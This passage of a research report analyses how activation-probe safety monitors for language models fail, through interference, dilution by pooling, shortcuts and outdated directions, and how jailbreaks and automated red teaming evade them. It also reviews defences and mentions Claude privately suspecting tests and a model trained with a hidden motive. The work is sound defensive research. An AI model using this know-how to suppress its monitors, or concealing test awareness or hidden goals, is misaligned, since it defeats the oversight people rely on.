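The two directions are 73° apart, an overlap of 0.29, though Llorente-Saguer describes them as near-orthogonal. Random directions in models of this size typically overlap by about 0.03, so the two probes share much more than chance would explain. Each probe still ranked prompts well when applied to the other's summary.

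The next test removed the last-token probe's direction from the activations. After retraining, last-token probes ranked prompts much less accurately. Their scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell by 0.19 to 0.40. The scores of retrained probes that use the largest values changed by at most 0.02. Without retraining, those probes' scores fell by at most 0.004, which is the more relevant result for a deployed monitor with fixed weights.

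So an input that affected only the last-token direction would barely change the second reading. Interference is less precise, because each interfering feature has its own direction and can raise or lower the second reading as well as the first.

Two probes also give limited protection against features selected to oppose both. If the probes read the same activation and their directions overlap by 0.3, the shortest change that lowers both readings by a given amount is only 24% longer than the shortest change that lowers only one by that amount. With perpendicular directions, it would be 41% longer. This calculation assumes that any change to the activation is possible, but text may not be able to produce the required change.

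The probes in Llorente-Saguer's experiment read different activations. Taking the largest value of each coordinate across tokens produces a vector that usually matches no single token's activation and isn't a simple sum of feature directions. Some of the angle between the probes may therefore come from how the activations were combined across tokens. The measurements don't establish whether the probes detect one feature in two ways or two separate features. All the prompts were single messages in ordinary English, and Llorente-Saguer identifies adversarial inputs as the most likely weakness of these probes.

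### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

A monitor can also give a harmless request a high score because the request really resembles a harmful one. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested this with 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair have the same topic and similar phrasing, but one is harmful and the other legitimate. In the paper's example, the harmful request is to adapt a malicious program for unauthorised use, and the legitimate one is to analyse it during an authorised investigation. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand.

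Schwarz trained linear probes on five language models, using general collections of harmful and harmless prompts, and set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. The table shows the range of results across the five models, with results for the main set of 70 pairs in the last column.

| Measure | General prompts | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random harmful request outscores a random harmless one | 99.6–99.9% | 70.1–86.0% |
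| Harmful requests caught | 94.4–97.8% | 94.3–100% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0–1.2% | 68.6–98.6% |

The harmful request scored higher in 83% to 93% of pairs. But scores varied so much between topics that no single threshold worked well for all pairs. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate was between 23% and 33%.

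Such errors can also occur without superposition. Suppose the features for harmful intent and for a dangerous topic are perpendicular, and every harmful training example has both at strength 1 while every harmless one has neither. A probe trained on the difference between the two groups gives both features equal weight because they always appear together in the training data. Harmful examples score 2 and harmless ones score 0, so a threshold of 1 separates the two groups perfectly. But a legitimate request with the topic feature at strength 1.2 triggers a false alarm, and a harmful request on an innocuous topic gets through if its intent feature has strength 0.9.

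Schwarz's text-only tests support this explanation. They used classifiers based on word frequencies, which give every word or two-word phrase its own coordinate and so involve no superposition. Their chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one fell from 97.6% on general prompts to 53.5% on the matched pairs. For a version using short character sequences, the chance fell from 98.7% to 56.7%.

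Common training datasets can contain even simpler shortcuts. Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful prompts in one widely used dataset all end with a full stop, while the harmless prompts in another almost never do. Final punctuation alone would have separated the two groups more than 99% of the time, so both studies removed it before training their probes.

The activations contained the information needed to tell the matched requests apart, so interference didn't make the distinction unreadable on these inputs. For three of the models, Schwarz trained simple classifiers, including a linear one, on some of the pairs and tested them on others. The classifiers ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 98% of the time, and 93% to 98% of the time on two separate collections of pairs.

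This doesn't show that the classifiers detected intent, because text-only classifiers trained on matched pairs also did well, and adding activations didn't measurably improve their results on the main set. No activation monitor can distinguish between two people who send exactly the same request when only one has permission to test the system, because the activations are identical.

Real similarity and superposition can also occur together. If language models arrange features as Prieto and colleagues' networks did, the directions for dangerous topics and harmful intent may overlap because the two often appear together. A false alarm could then come partly from that overlap and partly from the weight the probe learned to give the topic.

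### What a miss can reveal about its cause

Bailey and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found that activation monitors can be made to miss harmful behaviour that persists. Interference could explain such misses, but so could several mechanisms that don't involve superposition, and each explanation requires a different measurement.

| Possible cause | Measurement that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Interference | Removing unrelated active features restores the reading by the amount their overlaps predict, and the model still carries out the request |
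| A weaker feature | The strength of harmful intent is lower even after accounting for all other active features |
| Shortcuts in the training data | A text-only classifier trained on the same examples makes the same mistake |
| An outdated direction | The probe also misses ordinary harmful prompts, and retraining it on the current model fixes this |
| Averaging over a long text | Individual tokens score above the threshold, but the average is below it |
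| Rescaling of the activation | The reading is above the threshold before normalisation and below it afterwards |
| A changed request | An independent check finds that the reply gives no real help with the harmful task |

A monitor can fail because its direction is outdated. Llorente-Saguer trained a probe on the base version of Gemma 3 and applied it to the version trained to follow instructions. At a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the probe caught only 17.5% of harmful ones, compared with 75.1% for a probe trained on the newer version. Harmful intent was still easy to detect in the newer version, but along a direction 73° away from the one the original probe measured.

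Shortcuts in the training data can also cause misses without an attack. Schwarz tried three other kinds of classifier on the general prompts. They flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests in the matched pairs, far fewer than the original probes, but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

Negative contributions to a linear probe's low reading are evidence of superposition interference only if they come from overlap between features forced by the network's limited space, rather than from weights the probe learned from its training examples. Because an activation is a sum, researchers can always divide the reading into contributions from neurons, attention and the original token, or from SAE features and an unexplained remainder. Some of these contributions will usually be negative, whatever caused the probe to miss the input.

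Retraining the probe can help separate these causes, but it isn't conclusive. If the new training set includes the suspected features equally often in harmful and harmless examples, and the new probe stops responding to them, the old examples may have caused the response. But retraining can also stop a probe from responding to features whose directions overlap with harmful intent, as in the "cat" and "happy" example. It would be better evidence of interference if a linear probe still failed after such training while sparse recovery succeeded on the same activations.

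That comparison requires an accurate dictionary, and SAEs often learned the wrong directions even in simulations where the true ones were known. Researchers must also test their explanation by changing the activation. If they remove the contribution of a supposedly interfering feature, the monitor's reading should recover while the reply stays essentially the same. If the reply changes too, the feature was part of how the model processed the request.

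Researchers could test superposition more directly by training several language models on the same text with activations of different widths, fitting the same kind of monitor to each and comparing the monitors' errors on the same requests. If interference causes the misses, they should become rarer as the activations widen, while the errors of a text-only classifier stay the same. Wider models also tend to be more capable, so the experiment would have to separate the effect of wider activations from that of better understanding.

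## How activation monitors perform on inputs written to evade them

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published tests of activation monitors on inputs written to evade them. Neither company set out to measure interference, but both ran several monitors on the same inputs, and comparing the results helps narrow down why a monitor missed an input.

### The Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each probe uses the activations of one middle layer at every token of the prompt, but none from the model's reply. Cyber misuse is a hard test because harmful prompts closely resemble common requests from people who defend computer systems.

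The training data contained short harmful requests labelled by security experts, synthetic conversations that become harmful over several turns, and ordinary chat and coding traffic. It also contained harmless requests that look like attacks ("hard negatives"), such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. It included no prompts written to evade a monitor, and no very long prompts, because training on those took 22 times the resources.

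Two of the nine test sets consist of evasive inputs. For the first, the researchers applied published jailbreaks to the harmful requests from another test set, so the same requests appear with and without a jailbreak. For the second, they used automated red teaming, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests and an automatic grader checked that the model's response was still harmful.

Both sets are fixed, and every classifier received the same inputs. Someone who could test and revise inputs against a particular monitor might evade it more often.

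The researchers chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of its errors on validation data. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss, because real attacks are very rare. The validation data contained only short prompts, either ordinary or openly harmful, so the thresholds weren't tuned for evasive or long inputs.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

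A probe scores each token, and a pooling rule turns those scores into one score for the whole prompt. The simplest probe in the study takes their mean. Another linear probe, trained in the same way, keeps a running average *e* of the token scores *s*,

$$e_j = \tfrac{1}{2}s_j + \tfrac{1}{2}e_{j-1}$$

and uses the highest value that *e* reaches anywhere in the prompt. The newest token supplies half of the running average, the one before it a quarter, and so on, so only the last few tokens matter much.

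Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the threshold is 0. Fifty consecutive tokens express a harmful request and score 4 each, while the other 950 score −1. The mean score is −0.75, so the first probe misses the request. The second probe's running average jumps from −1 to 1.5 at the first harmful token, so the probe flags the request.

However, the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the prompt, as it does with repeated checks. If each token in a harmless text has an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 0.1% for a text of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. The study's long harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens.

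Pooling also affects how easily interference can cause errors. If the probe takes a mean, features that strongly oppose it in one part of the text can cancel a high reading in another. If it takes a maximum, an attacker trying to suppress the reading has to keep every part of the text below the threshold, while one trying to spoof it has to raise only one part above. Switching from a mean to a maximum therefore makes missed detections harder to cause and false alarms easier, even though the overlaps between features stay the same.

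Kramár and colleagues also tested attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. These probes aren't linear because they first pass the activations through a small neural network. The researchers selected one version for further experiments, which calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest.

### What the different pooling rules missed

The table compares three of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text monitor.

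| Result | Linear probe, mean | Linear probe, running average | Selected attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised short requests missed | 13.69% | 11.37% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Published jailbreaks missed | 70.48% | 2.95% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Automated red teaming missed | 47.56% | 14.15% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
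| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.55% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.20% | 75.41% | 11.48% | 19.67% |

The mean-pooled probe missed 70.48% of the published jailbreaks, but the other linear probe missed only 2.95% of the same inputs. Some part of nearly every jailbreak prompt therefore produced a high reading along the second probe's direction, so the first probe's misses are not strong evidence that evasive text can hide a concept from a linear probe. The researchers trained both probes in the same way but chose the best of 100 training runs separately for each, so the two may not measure exactly the same direction.

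Dilution is therefore a simpler explanation than interference for much of the first probe's failure, because a jailbreak can lower the mean by adding text with low scores. Results on prompts that were very long, but not otherwise designed to deceive a monitor, support this. The mean-pooled probe missed 99.13% of harmful requests placed among large amounts of code, while the running-average probe missed 1.73%.

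Despite its success, the running average raises many false alarms on long prompts and conversations. On ordinary short prompts, however, the two linear probes had almost the same false alarm rate, so a general tendency to flag more doesn't explain the difference on jailbreaks.

Both the running average and the attention probe caught harmful requests more often with a jailbreak than without one. They may have responded partly to the jailbreak's unusual text. The nine test sets don't show whether the probes detected harm or merely flagged anything that looked like a jailbreak, because they include no harmless requests with the same jailbreaks.

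Attention probes depend on pooling in the same way. One that takes a weighted average over the entire prompt missed 2.40% of the published jailbreaks and 43.39% of the red-teaming inputs. When the researchers used the highest token scores from an attention-trained probe instead, the miss rates fell to 0.8% and 3.94%. That version would be useless in practice because it flagged 43.97% of ordinary long prompts, while the averaging version flagged none. But its low miss rates suggest that the middle layer usually contains some sign of harm, even in inputs that the better-calibrated probes miss.

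The selected probe missed 42.46% of the inputs from automated red teaming, about five times its miss rate on undisguised requests, even with pooling over short windows. The cause could be interference, a weaker feature for harmful intent, or shortcuts learned from the training data, and the miss rates alone aren't enough to tell these apart.

### Text monitors miss many of the same inputs

Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading only the prompt's text, missed 20.65% of the automated red-teaming inputs. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.87%, and the smaller Flash Lite missed 41.76%, almost as many as the selected probe. Each of the three models also missed 8% to 11% of the published jailbreaks, several times the selected probe's rate.

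So monitors that don't read activations share this weakness. Some of these inputs may be hard for any monitor to recognise as harmful. Kramár and colleagues also suspect that some of the test prompts are mislabelled, which would lower the scores of both probes and text monitors.

The comparison doesn't rule out interference. A text monitor is also a language model, and its features probably overlap, so interference could in principle affect both kinds of monitor. The selected probe also missed about twice as many red-teaming inputs as Flash did. One possible explanation is that Flash understands disguised requests better because it uses a full language model to classify them, while the probe adds only a small calculation to activations that Gemini produced for another purpose.

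No classifier did best on every test set. Fifteen of the sixteen classifiers in the main comparison missed more than 2% of the published jailbreaks. The exception, an attention probe, had a false alarm rate of 43.97%. These jailbreaks were already public, so a determined attacker would probably find more effective ones.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade runs a probe on every prompt and a language model only when the probe is unsure. Kramár and colleagues estimate that running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model monitor. A cascade that combined their selected probe with the language model Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

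Sending more prompts to Flash reduced the overall error up to a point, after which the error rose again because Flash overruled the probe on prompts that the probe had classified correctly. Pairing the probe with Flash also worked better than pairing it with the more expensive Pro at every level of cost. Most of these comparisons have large uncertainty. The overall error also combines all nine test sets and gives most weight to false alarms, so a lower value doesn't necessarily mean that fewer evasive inputs get through.

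An input can get past a cascade in two ways. It can score below the probe's lower threshold, so the cascade never passes it to the language model, or it can score between the thresholds and be missed by the language model. Suppose 25% of evasive inputs score below the lower threshold and 50% score between the thresholds, and the language model misses a fifth of the second group. The cascade then misses 35% of evasive inputs. Even with a perfect language model, it would miss 25%.

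The lower threshold determines how much the second stage can protect against suppression. If it is set lower, interference has to reduce the reading further for an input to skip the second stage, but more harmless traffic goes to the language model, which uses more compute.

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which an attacker tailors inputs to get past a specific defence. They cite work arguing that reducing it is extremely difficult and may be impossible. Their conclusion applies to the whole system, including the language models, and doesn't depend on any particular explanation of why attacks succeed.

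### Anthropic's production system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a cascade that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe that scores the prompt and then the reply as the model writes it. A harmful request that looks innocent on its own can become recognisable once the model starts to answer.

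This design makes training harder, because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may begin with the same sentences. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for those sentences, although nothing in them is harmful yet.

Cunningham and colleagues solve this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens and weighting each position's error by the exponential of its averaged score. At the setting they used, a position with an averaged score of 3 counts about 55 times as much as one with a score of −1. The penalty is therefore small when the probe rates the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless, but large when it gives a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. Averaging also prevents a single token with an abnormal score from triggering the alarm. In use, a running average replaces the 16-token window because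 it requires storing only one number.

The researchers tested a probe of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers whose exchanges were not in the training data. They compared it with text classifiers, setting every threshold to refuse 0.1% of a standard set of ordinary conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than a small text classifier and almost as well as one about three times larger, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

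That probe takes the activations of all the model's layers together as input, and it performed worse when the researchers gave it fewer layers. More layers give a probe more activations to use, which should make interference easier to avoid. But different layers also hold different information, so using more of them would probably help even without interference.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores also correlated less with the text classifiers' scores than those scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe detects something the text classifiers miss.

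In the production system, the probe determines which exchanges the Haiku classifier examines. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe's score at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, which scored exchanges without blocking them, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. A harmful exchange therefore avoids the classifier only if its probe score is below a level that about one in eighteen real exchanges exceeds, which is a much stricter requirement than staying below a threshold for outright refusal.

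The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier Anthropic design that ran one language model classifier on every exchange.

### What the red teaming found

Anthropic paid people to look for a single attack that would get past the production system on eight dangerous questions. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. One attack, which took 30 hours to find, counted as a high-risk vulnerability, meaning it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack succeeded on all eight questions.

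Cunningham and colleagues report that their system with a probe had 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, or one in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four systems they compared. The previous cascade, which had no probe, had a rate of 0.009, based on five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. With so few vulnerabilities, the difference could easily be due to chance. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none almost half the time. The results suggest that adding the probe saved a great deal of computation without an obvious loss of protection, but they do not show that it made the system harder to evade.

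Red teaming can also miss weaknesses. Participants in the paid programme found no attack on the previous cascade that drew answers to every question in about as much detail as an unguarded model gives. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The production system could have similar weaknesses.

These tests count only detailed answers, so their results also depend on how much a disguise reduces the model's ability to help. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two jailbreaks that had worked against earlier text classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An input that gets past a monitor may therefore yield much less useful help, although the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

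The Anthropic and Google DeepMind results aren't directly comparable. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* points out that Anthropic's probe reads every layer and scores whole exchanges about weapons, while Google DeepMind's reads one layer and scores only prompts, in the harder field of cyber misuse. Any of these differences could explain Anthropic's lower miss rates. The same review notes that both studies concern misuse by people, and that neither examines whether a model could learn to evade a probe through training.

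### Activation monitors in late 2026

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative to probes that also reuses computation a model has already done. The method asks Claude for a short safety assessment after each of its responses. Claude has already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results, so the assessment needs only a brief instruction and a few tokens of output.

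For Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger language model classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any harm that both missed. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June 2026 the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not.

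Self-assessment uses the whole model instead of a few directions in its activations, so interference that causes errors in a linear probe doesn't necessarily cause errors in self-assessment. But the same model also received the evasive input, so if that input misled Claude about the purpose of the request, the assessment could repeat the mistake.

Anthropic uses it as an additional layer beside its other classifiers, and its interest in monitoring activations has also grown. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) attributes this interest to a concern that text-only monitors may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect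 activations directly.

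## Defences against interference and what each one covers

An input can use interference to hide a harmful request only if features overlap enough, a real input can produce the needed co-activation, the model can still act on the request, and no other signal reveals the input. A defence needs to break only one of these conditions. Some defences address the overlap, as adversarial training did in some toy networks and iterative recovery does after the fact. Others add a signal that the same interference is less likely to affect, as a cascade does when it passes a conversation to a language model.

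### Reserving a direction for one concept

The most direct way to remove overlap is to keep one concept's direction perpendicular to all the others. Stevinson and colleagues tried this in their toy classification task by forcing one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest during training, while the other classes still had to share the remaining dimensions. They then searched for input changes that made the network confuse two of the unprotected classes. These changes did not change the protected class's inputs, as their formula predicts, because the protected class overlaps with neither of the two.

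The test covered attacks between the unprotected classes, not attempts to hide or fake the protected one. The readout equation partly addresses those attempts, because it shows that other features cannot change the reading along the protected direction if none of them overlaps with it. An attack on a classifier could still raise a rival class's score above the protected class's. A monitor would benefit more from the same protection because it compares its reading with a fixed threshold instead of a rival score.

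Reserving a dimension for a monitored concept takes up little space. A model with 4,096 dimensions would have 4,095 left for everything else, which would raise the typical overlap between two random directions by about 0.01%. Reserving dimensions for 100 concepts would raise it by 1.2%, and for 1,000 concepts by 15%.

Retraining would take far more work. In the toy network, the researchers knew every class's direction and could constrain it. Nobody knows every direction in a language model, so developers would have to constrain everything that writes to the activation instead. The token vectors, the attention layers and all the neurons would need a zero in the reserved coordinate, except for a few components assigned to signal harmful intent. Training those components would take labelled examples, and developers would first have to decide what counts as harmful. Setting the coordinate to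 zero in a finished model would be quick, but it would delete whatever the model had stored there.

Even if a direction were protected from overlap where the monitor reads it, the reading would be only as reliable as the components that write to that direction. Those components take weighted sums of earlier activations, in which features still overlap. Gorton and Lewis argue that interference compounds in this way, because wrong feature strengths in one layer become inputs to the next.

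The model could also bypass a protected direction for harmful intent, since it may not need to represent the user's intent to carry out the request. A direction for the content of the harmful task would be harder to bypass, because the model needs that content to help. Suppressing that direction would tend to break the third condition too.

An operator who can't retrain the model can instead make the probe perpendicular to any set of known features, provided that the monitored direction isn't a linear combination of theirs. However, this increases interference from features outside the set. For random directions, if the probe is perpendicular to 2,048 features in 4,096 dimensions, only half the squared length of the monitored direction lies outside the space those features span. Once the operator rescales the probe to read the concept at full strength, it picks up 41% more interference from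 every feature outside the set. This may be worthwhile if the set contains the features that matter most, but compiling it requires an accurate dictionary of features.

### How much interference a threshold can absorb

If some overlap has to remain, an operator might try to prove that it's too small to matter. Gorton and Lewis explain that a network can learn negative biases that cancel small false readings, but only while the total interference stays bounded. A monitor's threshold can also screen out small false readings, but only under the same condition.

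Suppose that the monitored concept has a strength of at least *a* whenever it is present. Every other active feature has a strength of at most *A*, and its overlap with the probe is at most μ in either direction. Then *k* other features can shift the reading by at most *kA*μ. With a threshold of θ, interference can't cause an error as long as

$$k < \frac{\min(\theta,\; a-\theta)}{A\,\mu}$$

The threshold θ is the margin against spoofing, and *a* − θ is the margin against suppression. The guarantee covers the most features when θ is halfway between zero and *a*.

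With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap between one probe and any other feature is about 0.08. The table assumes that harmful intent has strength 1 when present.

| Threshold | Greatest strength of other features | Features tolerated without a miss | Features tolerated without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
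| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A guarantee for six features is of little use if ordinary text activates a hundred. To cover a hundred features at strength 1, no feature's overlap with the probe could exceed 0.005. Keeping random directions within that limit would take about a million dimensions, which is enough to give each of the million features its own dimension.

The formula also needs limits that nobody knows for a real language model. Researchers can calculate μ for the final layer of an image classifier because they can read every class direction from the weights, but in the middle of a language model, μ depends on the directions of all features, including any that the dictionary lacks. The largest strength in a sample of text isn't a safe value for *A*, because someone can deliberately write text that exceeds it. The minimum strength *a* may be lower for a disguised request than for any example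 in the validation data. An operator can estimate typical values of μ, *A* and *a*, but a guarantee requires worst-case values.

### Counting active features

The margin formula suggests a check that takes less compute. If interference has to come from many active features, the monitor could flag inputs that activate unusually many features. This check targets the fourth condition because it uses the unusual co-activation itself to detect the input.

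Gorton and Lewis counted active SAE features in ResNet18 on 100,000 images per condition, although they did so to test whether attacks exploit interference. Their single-step attack changes the image once, while their multi-step attack refines the change repeatedly.

| Part of the network | Ordinary images | Single-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
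| Layer 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Layer 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Layer 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Layer 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

At layer 4, the multi-step attack nearly tripled the count, but the single-step attack raised it by only two features. Gorton and Lewis's standard errors imply that the count typically varies by about 21 features between ordinary images. If the counts roughly follow a normal distribution, a threshold of about 161 features would flag 5% of ordinary images. It would also flag almost every image from the multi-step attack, but only about 5% of those from the single-step attack, which is no better than chance.

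A normal count at layer 4 is therefore no evidence that an image is safe. The single-step attack was more visible early in the network, where it raised counts by more than a quarter. By the same calculation, a check at layer 1 would catch roughly 40% of its images, so an operator who counts features should do so at several depths. However, single-step attacks usually fool networks less often than multi-step ones, so the average of 128.1 may include failed attacks as well as successful ones.

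Counting active features is also a poor way to detect interference from a few strongly opposed features. In the worked example with a hundred active features, seven or eight more were enough to cause a miss. If counts in a language model varied by about 17% between inputs, as they do at layer 4 of ResNet18, eight extra features would be only about half the normal variation.

Checking which features are active might reveal more than counting them, but the set also changes when the input changes in harmless ways. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares the active features before and after a change of wording in several families of open models. The share of features common to both versions fell under both paraphrase and attack. The paper adds that the model itself may behave differently on an adversarial input, so a changed set of features isn't necessarily a fault in the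 SAE. An operator using the set as an anomaly check would therefore have to allow for a lot of ordinary variation before treating it as suspicious.

### Measuring reconstruction error

Another anomaly check uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress activations and then reconstruct them. An autoencoder trained only on normal activations should reconstruct unusual ones badly. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to models that take both images and text. Its detector flags any input with a high reconstruction error. Because the autoencoder trains only on safe inputs, the method doesn't depend on a list of known attacks.

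However, interference can leave the reconstruction error low. In the triangle, harmful intent together with the other two features can produce the same activation as feature 2 alone. An autoencoder that has learned to reproduce feature 2 will then reconstruct that activation with zero error.

The exploratory CLIP test by Stevinson and colleagues suggests that something similar can happen in a real network. The SAE in that test reproduced most of whatever had misled CLIP, so most of it would not show up in reconstruction error, which measures only what an SAE fails to reproduce. The error will also rise on harmless inputs that differ from the training data, such as text in a rare language, so a strict threshold would produce false alarms for some legitimate users.

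### Several probes with different errors

An operator can also add more probes and raise an alarm if any of them fires. This targets the fourth condition, and its value depends on how often the probes fail on the same inputs. Suppose two probes each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 1% of harmful requests get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do. If both probes miss the same requests, the second catches no additional harmful requests and adds its own false alarms.

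Placing the probes at different layers doesn't make their errors independent. The activation is a running sum, so an interfering vector that one layer adds remains in later layers unless something cancels it. Probes trained on the same examples can also learn the same shortcuts, and every probe will perform poorly if the feature for harmful intent is weak.

Even probes on two different models can share weaknesses if the models arrange their features in similar ways. Some of the toy networks that Stevinson and colleagues trained did so, and two language models trained on much of the same text might too, although nobody has measured this for safety monitors.

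A probe's performance can depend as much on where in a layer it reads as on which layer it reads. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) compared three extraction points in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2: the running sum, the attention output and the neuron output. The comparison used a ranking score that gives extra weight to low false alarm rates. For requests about chemical weapons, probes on neuron outputs beat probes on the running sum by 6.6 to 12 percentage points. For biological weapons, the best alternative to the running sum beat it by 1.5 to 3.6 points.

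Lower interference is one possible reason, because a component's own output contains fewer contributions than the running sum. But these probes take activations from all layers together. A probe given every running sum can subtract each from the next to recover what the attention and neurons added between them, so it has most of the same information. Another possible reason is that training finds good weights more easily when the contributions are already separate. He and colleagues compare the probes' accuracy, which doesn't show whether the probes miss the same requests.

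### Requiring agreement across a passage

The main proposal by He and colleagues is a probe that bases its score on several stretches of text, to stop single technical words from triggering false alarms in harmless scientific conversations. The probe scores each token and averages the scores over every window of 16 tokens. During training, the score for a whole exchange is the mean of its eight highest windows, whereas comparable earlier probes gave most weight to the single highest. A penalty on harmless exchanges also discourages isolated high scores.

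At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless exchanges, the method had a 35.55% higher detection rate than strong earlier probes. It is still a linear probe, with about 262,000 parameters, and it matched a fine-tuned text classifier with 90 million parameters on biological weapons.

The individual parts of the method made less difference in the chemical weapons tests. On Llama 3.1, the ranking score rose from 78.93% to 80.96% with the eight-window rule and to 81.68% when the penalty was added, but the standard deviations were about 1 to 3 points. The gains on the other two models were similar in size and more consistent.

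The effect may be modest partly because the eight windows can overlap heavily. Each window starts one token after the previous one, so eight of them fit into 23 tokens, and a single token with an extreme score appears in 16 windows. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee that the evidence comes from different parts of the conversation. Spacing the windows further apart would make the test of agreement stricter, but a harmful request confined to one short passage would be easier to miss.

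Agreement between windows also gives little protection against a feature that is active throughout a passage, because the feature shifts every window in the same direction. He et al. found that their probe still performed worse in long professional conversations full of technical terms. Interference from the topic could contribute to this, and so could any weight the probe learned to give the topic itself.

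He and colleagues also tested whether the probe still worked when harmful text was encoded. On text that Llama 3.1 couldn't decode, the probe ranked harmful and harmless exchanges correctly only about 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. After fine-tuning taught the model to read the encoded text, the same probe reached 98.85%, close to its 99.90% on plain text. The signal therefore appeared once the model could understand the request, which is when monitoring is needed. However, the encodings disguised the wording and weren't designed to activate features that oppose the probe. He and colleagues state that they did not fully account for attackers who tailor inputs to the probe.

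### Turning activations into text

All the probes above reduce an activation to a score for one concept. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into a short English text. An NLA consists of two networks that start as copies of the monitored model. The verbaliser writes an explanation of the activation, and the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from the explanation alone.

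Both networks first learn from summaries of text that another model wrote, which is enough to recover 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions. In the Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied, this raised the recovered share to between 60% and 80%.

An NLA targets the fourth condition, because its explanation could mention a harmful request that a probe had missed. Nobody has to name the concept in advance. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it may extract information that no weighted sum can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this as a possibility, but their experiments don't test it separately.

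NLAs do recover information that a model leaves out of its replies. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. In 16% of cases, the NLA's explanations showed signs that Claude suspected a test, although it never said so. For real conversations on Claude.ai, the figure was below 1%. In another experiment, an AI auditor investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. With an NLA, the auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

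An explanation can allow a good reconstruction and still omit the concept that matters. If a hundred equally strong features are active and nearly perpendicular, each accounts for about 1% of the activation's squared length, so an explanation that omitted harmful intent could still allow a 99% accurate reconstruction. Whether an explanation includes the relevant concept can also depend on the layer. In the hidden-motive experiment, an NLA trained near the middle of the model produced terms related to the motive, but NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model didn't.

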